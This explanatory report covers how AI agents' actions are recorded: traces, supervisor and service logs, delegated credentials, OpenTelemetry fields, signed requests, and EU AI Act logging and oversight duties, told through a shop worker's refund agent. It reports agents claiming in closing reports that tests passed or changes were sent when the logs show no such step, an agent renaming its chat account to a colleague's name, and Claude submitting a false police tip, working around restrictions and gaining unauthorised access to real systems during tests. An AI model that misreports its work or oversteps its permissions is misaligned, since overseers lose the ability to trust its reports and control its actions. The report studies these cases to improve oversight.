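Agents can also save programs that work and reuse them. A later trace may then contain only the saved program's name, so an investigator would need the version that existed when the agent ran it.

The missing calls can still be recorded elsewhere. In Varda and Pai's design, the program runs in a sandbox with no internet access and sends each call to a supervisor, the part of the harness that holds the access keys. The supervisor forwards the call to the right MCP server. It could log every call and reply, although the model sees neither. The sandbox is a poor place to keep records because Cloudflare creates a new one for each program and discards it afterwards.

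In the version Carey describes, the program runs on Cloudflare's server. The agent has two tools, one for searching the description of Cloudflare's API and one for running code against the API. These give it access to more than 2,500 operations and take up about 1,000 tokens, compared with 1.17 million for a conventional set of tool descriptions. But the customer's harness only sends the program and receives what it returns, so the customer would need Cloudflare's log to see the individual requests.

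| Record | What it can contain | What it may lack |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's trace | The program and whatever it printed | The individual calls and their results |
| The supervisor's log | Each call that it forwarded, with the reply | Calls by a program that runs on the service's side |
| The service log | Each request that reached the service | The user's instruction, and requests to other services |

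Companies may adopt these programs without thinking about the effect on their records. Cloudflare's *Code mode for MCP server portals* (2026) announced code mode for portals, which put several MCP servers behind one gateway. It is on by default for every portal, but an agent has to connect through an address that requests it. The agent then sees a single tool called `code` instead of each server's separate tools. As with Salesforce's new server, administrators would have to rely more on the agent's permissions.

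Anthropic counts some of the missing data as a benefit. A program can copy customers' contact details from a spreadsheet to Salesforce without the model reading them, and the harness can replace email addresses and phone numbers with placeholders. Private data is then less likely to end up in a log by accident. Dana's shop would have good reason not to keep every intermediate result. For refunds, it would mostly need the order number, the amount and the shop's reply. The supervisor could write these to a file that the model never reads, so the record would use no tokens. Saving tokens is therefore a reason to keep the data away from the model, but a poor reason to have no record of the calls.

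### What agents write about their own work

A trace often combines tool calls, which the harness records as they happen, with a plan, commentary and closing report, which the agent writes. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, the September 2026 study cited earlier on declining attention, compares what agents wrote with what they did. It covers 355,942 tool calls from 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. About 83% of the sessions used Claude Code.

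The researchers had an AI model split each closing report into separate claims, then used simple rules and the model to match the claims to calls. On average, a report mentioned 9.4% of the session's actions. In another test, the model tried to list the kinds of action the agent had taken, using only the report. Its lists scored 0.20 on average, where 1 is a perfect match with the log.

These figures sound worse than they are. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. Each claim could match only one action, so a sentence such as "I updated all twelve files" counted for one. Even a perfectly truthful list of four actions would have scored poorly against a log of 59:

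2 × 4 / (4 + 59) = 0.13

The study therefore shows mainly that reports are short, which is what most users want. More usefully, it found that reports were almost equally thin whether or not the work was good. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, the report left out only about 1.6 percentage points more of the actions, so an overseer can't treat a thin report as a sign of poor work.

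Reports can also be wrong. The researchers compared 99 claims with the logs by hand and found an action to support only 36. They had chosen claims from each of the AI model's verdict categories, so the share among all claims could be quite different. Some of their examples were:

| What the agent reported | What the log contained |
|---|---|
| All the tests had passed | Twelve actions that read or searched files, and no test run |
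| It had sent its changes to the shared copy of the project | Edits and a status check, but no command to send them |
| It had created a request to merge some code | Checks on an automated build, and no command to create the request |

An unsupported claim may still be true. The tests may have passed in an earlier session, or a person may have created the merge request. But a developer who read "All tests pass" would assume the agent had just run them.

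An AI model was a lenient checker of these claims. It marked 66 of the 99 as supported, including 37 for which the researchers found no support. It rejected only seven that they accepted. The researchers decided not to rely on its overall rate of unsupported claims. Companies that have one model check another's reports should expect similar leniency, at least if they use a small model like the one in this study, Claude Haiku 4.5.

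The study also asked whether agents describe what they planned instead of what they did. Agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of their planned steps. To see which version the report resembled, the researchers sorted the steps into broad types, such as reading and editing, and calculated:

drift = share of the report's steps that match the plan − share that match the log

Steps count as matching only if they come in the same order. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run a test, but instead reads it and then edits it twice. If it reports an edit and a test, all of the reported steps match the plan and half match the log, so the drift is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A score above zero means the report is closer to the plan than to the log.

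The median score was zero, and 38.7% of sessions scored above it. Scores rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55. The researchers conclude that when agents abandon a plan, their reports still lean towards it. However, the formula guarantees part of this pattern. If an agent carries out its whole plan in order, every step the report shares with the plan is also in the log, so the score cannot be above zero. The researchers checked that the lengths of the three records did not explain the result, but this check does not remove the effect of the formula.

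Developers were no more likely to correct the code afterwards if the agent had departed from its plan, so abandoning a plan was not in itself a sign of bad work. An agent that learns something halfway through a job should often change course. This becomes a problem for an overseer when the report hides the change. Dana, for example, would need to know if her agent had agreed to read the notes on both orders and then skipped them.

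Software could show the plan, the calls and the report side by side, and alert Dana that no call had fetched the notes. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* recommends treating claims about results differently from claims about actions. "I refunded order 4472" can link to the refund call, but "the customer has her money" should link to whatever the agent did to check that she received it. If the log contains no such check, the display could mark the claim as unverified.

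The closing message may not even come from an agent. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) searched the raw logs of 58 failed runs by Magentic-One, a team of agents. In 26 of them, a content filter had stopped the agent in charge, and the harness produced a final answer that no agent had written. People who had labelled these runs for an earlier dataset mostly blamed one of the other agents. They had the complete logs, but the format made a software failure look like an agent's mistake. A harness could avoid this by labelling any text it writes.

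### Whose name is in the log

A service identifies people by their credentials. When Dana logs in to the shop's website, the site gives her browser a temporary code, which the browser sends with every later request. If an agent uses her browser, its requests carry the same code, so the shop can't tell her clicks from the agent's in its log.

Using an API does not solve the problem by itself. Many services use OAuth, a standard that lets someone authorise an application to act on their account without handing over a password. The service issues a token, a digital key that the application presents with each request. Anthropic's *Building agents that reach production systems with MCP* describes a "vault" that stores users' tokens and inserts them into an agent's connections. This is convenient and keeps the tokens out of developers' code. But if the service logs only the account behind each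 token, the agent's calls will still appear under the user's name, even though they are structured and readable.

A delegated credential can carry more information than a shared login, because it can identify both who gave permission and which application received it. It can also grant less access. The Cloudflare server that Carey describes limits the token to the permissions users select when they connect an agent. If Dana connected her agent to the shop this way, she could leave out the right to export the customer list, and she could later withdraw the agent's access without changing her own password.

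The choice of credential affects what an investigator can find out about the refund:

| Credential | Possible entry in the shop's log | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's login | Dana refunded $38 | Whether Dana or her agent did it |
| A token that Dana delegated | The support agent, acting for Dana, refunded $38 | Whether Dana asked for this particular refund |
| The agent's own account | The support agent refunded $38 | Which of the support workers asked for it |

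Giving the agent its own account is therefore only a partial fix if 20 people share the agent. The log would separate the agent's mistakes from theirs, but would no longer show who set the task. The delegated token produces the best log entry of the three, if the shop records both the agent's name and the person's. Adding a task number to every call would let an investigator go from the refund in the shop's log to Dana's instruction in the trace without matching them by time.

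This also matters for fairness to Dana. If the agent refunds the wrong customer under her login, she may have to prove she didn't do it, and the best evidence may be a trace held by the agent's maker. With a delegated credential, the shop's own log would show that an agent was involved, but not whether she had given it a bad instruction.

Agents can put misleading names in a record without anyone intending it. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent, which was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and never changed it back. It sent the question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Someone reading the chat later could easily have thought Alex wrote the message.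 A log that stores a fixed account number as well as the displayed name would prevent this mistake.

Some services don't ask for an identity. A public web form may accept a message from anyone, and its operator may have no reason to suspect that an agent filled it in.

### Records that nobody reads in time

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a website run for the Philadelphia police. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in the site's records, where it had been marked as spam and not forwarded to them.

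Anthropic notified Philadelphia police on 7 October, 81 days after the false homicide tip was submitted, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report that Anthropic discovered the incident more than two months after it happened.

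The website had a record of the tip, and Anthropic's record evidently had enough information to identify the model and the date. The spam filter prevented any harm to the investigation, but it also gave the police no reason to look at the message or ask who had sent it. A better interface would not have helped much, since the tip was presumably readable all along.

Two days after notifying the police, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The report describes cases in which Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions on data or tools, or ran commands on a server through a flaw in its software. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world effects, and that it has notified each agency. It attributes most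 of the behaviour to "persistence", in which Claude gets around an obstacle when it should stop. The effects were small partly because of which sites and forms were involved, so they are a poor guide to how much harm a delay of this length could do elsewhere.

A more serious set of incidents also went unnoticed for months. In tests of their hacking skills, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems because a set-up mistake had left the tests connected to the internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed its records of these tests only after OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident. Chan (2026), in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*, adds that two of the three affected companies had not noticed anything.

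Even a deliberate search can miss part of the record. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The company had overlooked another set of transcripts from tests with internet access, which staff came across in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. That set contained a fourth incident, from January.

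Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. People could not have done this by reading. At an impossibly quick ten seconds each, the flagged transcripts alone would have taken:

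9,200,000 × 10 seconds = about 25,600 hours

That is nearly 13 years of full-time work. A search this large is practical only because software can process the transcripts as text, which is an argument for structured records. The search also depends on someone choosing what to look for. In the Philadelphia case, visiting websites was part of the task, so a sign of internet access would not have made the transcript stand out. The lenient verdicts in the study of agents' reports are a reason to have people check a sample of what Claude reviewed, including transcripts it classified as harmless.

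Agents also overlook evidence in their own logs. Wang, Wen and colleagues studied 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the log already contained evidence against the mistaken belief before the run failed. In 88% of those runs, or about 60 of the 95, no agent acted on the evidence. The median mistake arose 18% of the way through the run, so there was often plenty of time to correct it.

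Claude annotated these runs using written rules and had high confidence in only 38 of the 95 records. A reader who knows that a run failed can also spot the evidence more easily than an agent in the middle of the job. Still, the finding suggests a use for a separate checker that reads the log during the run and compares the agent's beliefs with what the software has returned. Wang, Wen and colleagues think such checkers could catch many of the mistakes, but they have not tested one.

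Anthropic has since added a faster check to its own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes using a classifier, a model that sorts actions into categories, to look for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. If the classifier flags an action, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This addresses the delay, but only for the behaviours the classifier covers.

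Dana's shop could do something similar on a smaller scale. It could hold any refund above a set amount until someone has looked at it, and send Dana a daily list of the orders that agents cancelled. To make sure the list gets read, the shop would need to name someone to read it and set a deadline before the warehouse releases the items.

### Messages between agents

When several agents share a job, overseers also need to see the instructions the agents give one another. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, examines this in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026). It lists communication between agents as one of four things people can monitor to oversee AI, along with a model's internal computations, written reasoning and actions, all of which could become less useful for oversight. The institute interviewed 25 experts and identified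 more than twenty ways current oversight could get worse. It warns that some of the loss could go unnoticed because developers do not routinely track many of the properties that oversight depends on.

This is a forecast based on expert opinion and a review of research, so it does not show how much visibility people have already lost. The experts disagreed on whether monitoring an AI system's actions will be enough to prevent harm.

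Suppose Dana's agent passes the duplicate order to a second agent at the warehouse with the message "Customer does not want the order". The second agent finds two orders from her and cancels both. Its log would contain two valid calls that fit its instruction, and the log of Dana's agent would contain a correct cancellation request from Dana. Only the message between the agents would show where the mistake came from, and neither the shop's order page nor its service log would normally include that message.

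To trace such a mistake, the shop would have to keep a human-readable copy of the message, with its sender, recipient and task number. In the 95 failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues examined, 11 of the original faults lay in the messages, shared notes or handovers that coordinated the agents. Ten of those arose while the task's goal and limits were being set, so someone who read the opening brief might have caught them before any agent acted on it.

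## Who has to keep a record that people can use

When an agent works through the shop's order page, Dana can follow it at no extra cost because the shop already had to build the page for its staff. An agent that calls an API needs no page, so somebody would have to pay separately to give Dana a readable view of its work, and most of the benefit may go to somebody else.

Suppose a developer takes 80 hours, at a cost of 6,000 dollars, to build a history page that describes in plain words what agents did to each order. The page saves the shop 2,500 dollars in staff time, saves the courier 1,500 dollars in misdirected parcels and spares customers trouble worth 3,000 dollars. The total benefit of 7,000 dollars exceeds the cost, but a shop that paid the full cost itself would lose 3,500 dollars.

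Each party has some reason to pay and some reason to leave it to the others:

| Party | Reason to pay for a record | Reason to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| User | Can show that the agent made a mistake, and not she | Rarely controls the software or the budget |
| Employer | Can correct errors and answer complaints | Gains little from preventing harm to outsiders |
| Agent maker | Can improve the agent and attract business customers | The trace may become evidence against it |
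| Service operator | Needs a log for billing and security anyway | Has little use for the user's instruction |
| Insurer | Can check claims and set prices | Needs many comparable records first |
| Regulator | Can investigate harm to people outside the contract | Depends on records that others keep |

The employer probably has the strongest day-to-day reason to keep a usable record, since it is responsible for the refund and can choose which agent to buy. An insurer could add pressure by refusing to cover mistaken refunds that have no record. But neither has much reason to make the record readable for the customer, and a small shop can't dictate what an agent maker or a courier logs. A law could require these businesses to keep records that customers can read.

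### Logging and oversight under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act places different duties on providers, which develop AI systems or put them on the market, and deployers, which use them in their work. Its main rules on records and oversight cover only "high-risk" systems. Some are in regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I), and others are used for purposes such as hiring, credit scoring or law enforcement (Annex III).

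Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* reproduces the text, which requires logs that help people identify risks, follow the system after its sale and monitor its operation. The article sets minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. Those logs must include when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. Providers of all other high-risk systems have to work out which events are relevant.

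The European Commission's *Article 14* requires designers to include "appropriate human-machine interface tools" so that people can oversee the system effectively while it is running. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, override it and bring it to a safe stop. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

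The agent itself doesn't need to use a screen for any of this. A provider could meet the requirement by pairing an agent that calls APIs with a control panel that lets people do these things. But Article 14 sets no minimum standard for how well the panel must work, such as the share of planted errors that overseers must catch. This matters because people using the displays described earlier caught about half of an agent's wrong answers.

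Providers must keep the automatic logs for at least six months, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 19*, and deployers have a matching duty under Article 26. Both duties cover only logs "under their control". The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, and tell workers before using it at their workplace.

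Six months is a short time to keep logs that an investigation may need. In August 2026, Anthropic's staff found the fourth of its hacking incidents in records from January. A company that deleted its logs after six months could have lost that evidence before anyone looked for it.

### Later dates and exemptions

The EU amended the Act in July 2026. The four articles themselves stayed as they were, as the list of changes in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, but they will apply later than planned. The official text, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), sets these dates:

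| High-risk systems | Previous date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Lawmakers blamed the delay on late technical standards and on national authorities that were not ready. For now, no company has to keep a log under these articles. The Act is expected to take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

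Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Agent makers replace models and add tools every few months, so many agents could lose this exemption quickly. But a maker might argue that a new model behind the same product is not a significant design change. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed significantly.

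The amendments also strengthen enforcement against some large agent makers. The Commission's AI Office will supervise most systems in which the same company or group of companies develops both the model and the product built on it. The office can order such a company to keep all the data and documents needed to check compliance. An order could preserve a trace that the company would otherwise delete, but only if the office issues it before the deletion.

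### Whether an ordinary office agent is high-risk

Dana's agent cancels and refunds orders, which is not one of the uses listed in Annex III, so her shop would have no duty under these articles to log the agent's calls, appoint an overseer or keep any records for six months. A wrong refund could still matter a great deal to the customer, who would have to rely on consumer law, data protection law and the shop's own complaints procedure rather than the Act.

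The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that they come under the existing definitions of AI systems and models. The bans on harmful manipulation apply to agents, and since August 2026 the transparency rules also apply to those that interact with people or generate content. The high-risk duties apply only to agents that count as high-risk. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary".

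A general-purpose agent could be classified as high-risk because of how its provider markets it. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, if a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as part of the system's intended purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertisements showed the agent sorting job applications.

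Under this reading, the maker of Dana's agent would have to either exclude such uses throughout its materials or accept the high-risk duties for a product that mostly does office chores. Accepting the duties would also improve the records of Dana's refunds. But the guidelines are a draft and will not bind the courts, and providers make the initial assessment themselves.

The shop could also become the provider of a high-risk system if it bought an agent sold only for customer support and used it to rank applicants for Dana's job. It would then have a provider's duties as well as a deployer's.

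Even for a high-risk agent, the Act covers only some of the records an investigator may need. The duty to keep logs applies only to logs the AI system generates, which leaves out the courier's website log and the log of an outside server that runs the agent's programs. Under the amended Article 25, suppliers of tools and services used in a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. That could help the provider get the missing records, but it gives Dana no right to see them. The article also exempts most free and open-source tools offered to the public.

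People who use an agent only for themselves have no deployer duties, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a version of the Act with the changes marked. This is sensible, since few people could run a formal logging system for their shopping. The agent's maker may still have duties if the agent is high-risk, but personal shopping agents usually aren't.

### Which fields go into a trace

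Alan Chan and colleagues proposed much of the current approach to agent records in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024). They described three measures: identifiers that show which agent is involved in an interaction, real-time monitoring that flags problematic behaviour, and activity logs that people can examine later. They also warned that these measures could threaten privacy and concentrate power in the companies that run them.

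Agent makers have adopted logs and monitoring most readily, partly because they need both to run their products. Anthropic's classifier and OpenAI's reviewing model are forms of real-time monitoring, and Salesforce sells session records to its customers. Identifiers have spread more slowly, because a service can use them to block an agent.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for software's operating records, has written conventions for AI agents. The basic unit is a span, a timed record of one operation. Each span has an identifier and usually points to the span that started it, so software can rebuild the order of events. Under the conventions as they stood in late 2025, a span for Dana's refund could contain these fields:

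| Field | Value in Dana's refund | Recorded by default? |
|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | `execute_tool` | Yes |
| `gen_ai.tool.name` | `refund_payment` | Yes |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | An identifier for this call | Yes, if available |
| `error.type` | The kind of error, if the call failed | Yes |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | Order 4472, 38 dollars | No |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | The shop's reply | No |

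Other spans hold the agent's name, the model, a conversation number and the tokens used. The conventions make inputs and results optional because they may contain private data. A harness can therefore follow the standard and still produce a trace that shows a refund but not the order or the amount. Dana's employer would have to turn on the input and result fields, and then protect the data in them.

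A common format also can't add information that the recorded action lacked. For a click on the order page, a valid span might contain only the tool name `computer` and a pair of coordinates. The conventions defined no fields for who approved an action, which rule allowed it or whether anyone can undo it. Companies can add such fields themselves, but each company's software may name them differently.

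OpenTelemetry can pass a trace number from one service to the next in a standard line of text attached to each request. This number could serve as the shared task number suggested earlier if the shop and the courier both saved it. But the courier has little reason to save it for a stranger's agent, and ordinary websites generally ignore it.

### What a signed request proves

A program writes its own user-agent string, so any program can copy another's. A digital signature is much harder to forge. The agent's maker keeps a private key secret and publishes the matching public key on its website. Its software uses the private key to sign parts of each request, such as the name of the receiving site and the signature's start and expiry times. The site fetches the public key and uses it to check the signature. Because the signature expires quickly, a copied request is harder to reuse later.

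The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, published a general method for signing web requests in 2024. One of its working groups has been adapting this method for bots and agents under the name Web Bot Auth. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, since withdrawn, began signing its requests this way in 2025.

A valid signature proves that the request came from someone with the maker's key and that nobody altered the signed parts. If the software signs only the site's name and the time, the signature does not cover the refund amount. It also does not show which user the agent was working for, or whether she wanted the refund. A delegated credential, described earlier, can identify the user, so a service needs both the signature and the credential to know which maker's agent acted and with whose permission.

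Zhu and Cai make a similar point about agents that publish signed descriptions of their abilities for other agents to read. The signature protects the description from tampering but does not show that the agent has those abilities. Likewise, authentication establishes who is making a request but not whether the request makes sense.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. Its early work included a request for advice on securing agents and a concept paper on applying existing identity and authorisation standards to them. The questions in the paper include how organisations could link an agent's actions to the person who authorised them, and how they could keep logs that nobody can change unnoticed. Those questions apply to Dana's shop, but the paper doesn't specify which fields a developer should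 record.

### One record for both routes

Dana's agent may cancel an order through an API and stop the parcel through a website. A shared record layer would describe both actions in the same way and apply the same rules to them. Zhu and Cai recommend separating three decisions: the action the model proposes, the harness's decision to allow it, and the service's final authorisation. An invented entry for the refund could keep them apart like this:

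```
task:         T-1093, "Cancel the duplicate order and refund her"
asked by:     Dana
agent:        support-agent, version 12
proposed:     refund order 4472, 38.00 dollars
rule:         refunds below 50 dollars, allowed
permission:   key 17, refunds only
route:        screen
service:      accepted
check after:  order page shows "Refunded"
```

If the agent had used the API, only one line of this entry would have to change. Dana could read the entry without knowing anything about coordinates or API keys, and software could search it.

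To fill in such an entry, the layer has to stand between the agent and everything the agent can act on. For an API, the layer can read the operation and its inputs directly. For a website, it can inspect the request the browser sends after a click, as the *ceLLMate* extension described earlier does, and translate that request into "refund order 4472". The layer should also hold the keys and be the agent's only way onto the network. Otherwise, an agent with a command line could send a request around the layer, and the record would look complete even though that request was missing.

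Desktop software is harder to cover, because a click may change a file without sending any request. The layer would then have to combine button labels with screenshots from before and after the click. Hu and colleagues cite an estimate from a 2018 publication that 60 to 80% of companies' workflows are accessible only through graphical interfaces, particularly in older systems in finance and healthcare. The share may well have fallen since, but a record that covered only APIs would still miss a great deal.

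The rules also need to cover an action's effect. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an API call or shell command is often easier to audit than a click but usually gives the agent more direct power over files, networks or programs. A limit of 20 actions an hour would stop an agent that was harmlessly scrolling through a list, but allow a single command that cancelled 200 orders. A limit on the total refunded would work equally well whether the agent used a screen or a machine interface.

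Chen and colleagues also distinguish when a failure becomes visible from when someone made it possible, which is a good reason to include the permission in every entry. In the PocketOS case, a list of the agent's actions that day would not have shown who had created the key or why.

The layer would cost money to build and to update whenever a website changed. A large employer might pay for this, or an agent maker might spread the cost over many customers. An agent maker that did so would control both the agent and the main evidence about it. Sending the customer a copy of each entry immediately would make it harder for the maker to change the evidence later.

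### Storage, privacy and the people in the record

Storage is a small part of the cost. Take the 50 agents from the earlier illustration, which perform 10,000 actions an hour, and suppose they work eight hours a day on 130 working days in six months. If a screenshot takes half a megabyte and a written entry takes two kilobytes, and storage costs two cents per gigabyte a month, the full six months of records would need:

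| What the company keeps for each action | Storage for six months of work | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|
| One screenshot | 5,200 gigabytes | $104 |
| One written entry | 20.8 gigabytes | $0.42 |

Reviewing records costs far more than storing them. In the same illustration, checking only the irreversible actions took about 13 minutes an hour. At 30 dollars an hour, that is about 53 dollars a day, so two days of checking would cost as much as storing every screenshot for a month. A company that says it can't afford to keep records probably means the work of organising, protecting and reviewing them.

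Privacy is a better reason to keep less. A screenshot of the order page can contain the customer's address, the note about her sister, who never dealt with the shop, and another customer's name in a side panel. A written entry can leave all of this out. Screen agents' records therefore tend to be more intrusive as well as larger, although an API that returns a customer's whole profile can cause the same problem if the harness saves every reply.

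The AI Act sets no rule for balancing these interests. Its six-month minimum applies unless other EU or national law provides otherwise, particularly data protection law, which generally forbids keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires. The shop could keep written entries for a year and delete screenshots after 30 days unless someone had complained, but it would lose some evidence. If the agent ignored a gift note and the customer complained after two months, the written entry would show a valid refund, and the screenshot with the note would be gone.

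Records also gather private data where thieves and curious colleagues can search it. The shop can reduce this risk by replacing names with codes, storing the list matching codes to names separately, and logging every time someone opens a record. It should never keep passwords or access keys in the records, because anyone who copied a record could then act as the agent.

Dana may worry most about her employer reading the trace. A trace made to supervise her agent also contains every instruction she gave it and when, how long she took to answer a prompt, and how often she changed her mind. A manager could use this to rank support workers without collecting anything new. Workers who expect that may give their agents fewer written instructions, or approve requests quickly to improve their response times, and both would make oversight worse.

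The AI Act gives workers some protection because Annex III classes AI systems intended to monitor and evaluate their performance and behaviour as high-risk. AI software that used a refund agent's traces to rate Dana could therefore fall under the high-risk rules even if the agent itself did not. Her employer would then have to tell her and her representatives before using that software. The Act also lets member states protect workers more strongly, for instance by supporting collective agreements about what employers may do with such data.

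Such an agreement could limit the use of traces to correcting errors and investigating complaints, and bar their use for performance ratings. It could also give Dana access to the entries about her own tasks, in case she had to show what she had asked the agent to do.
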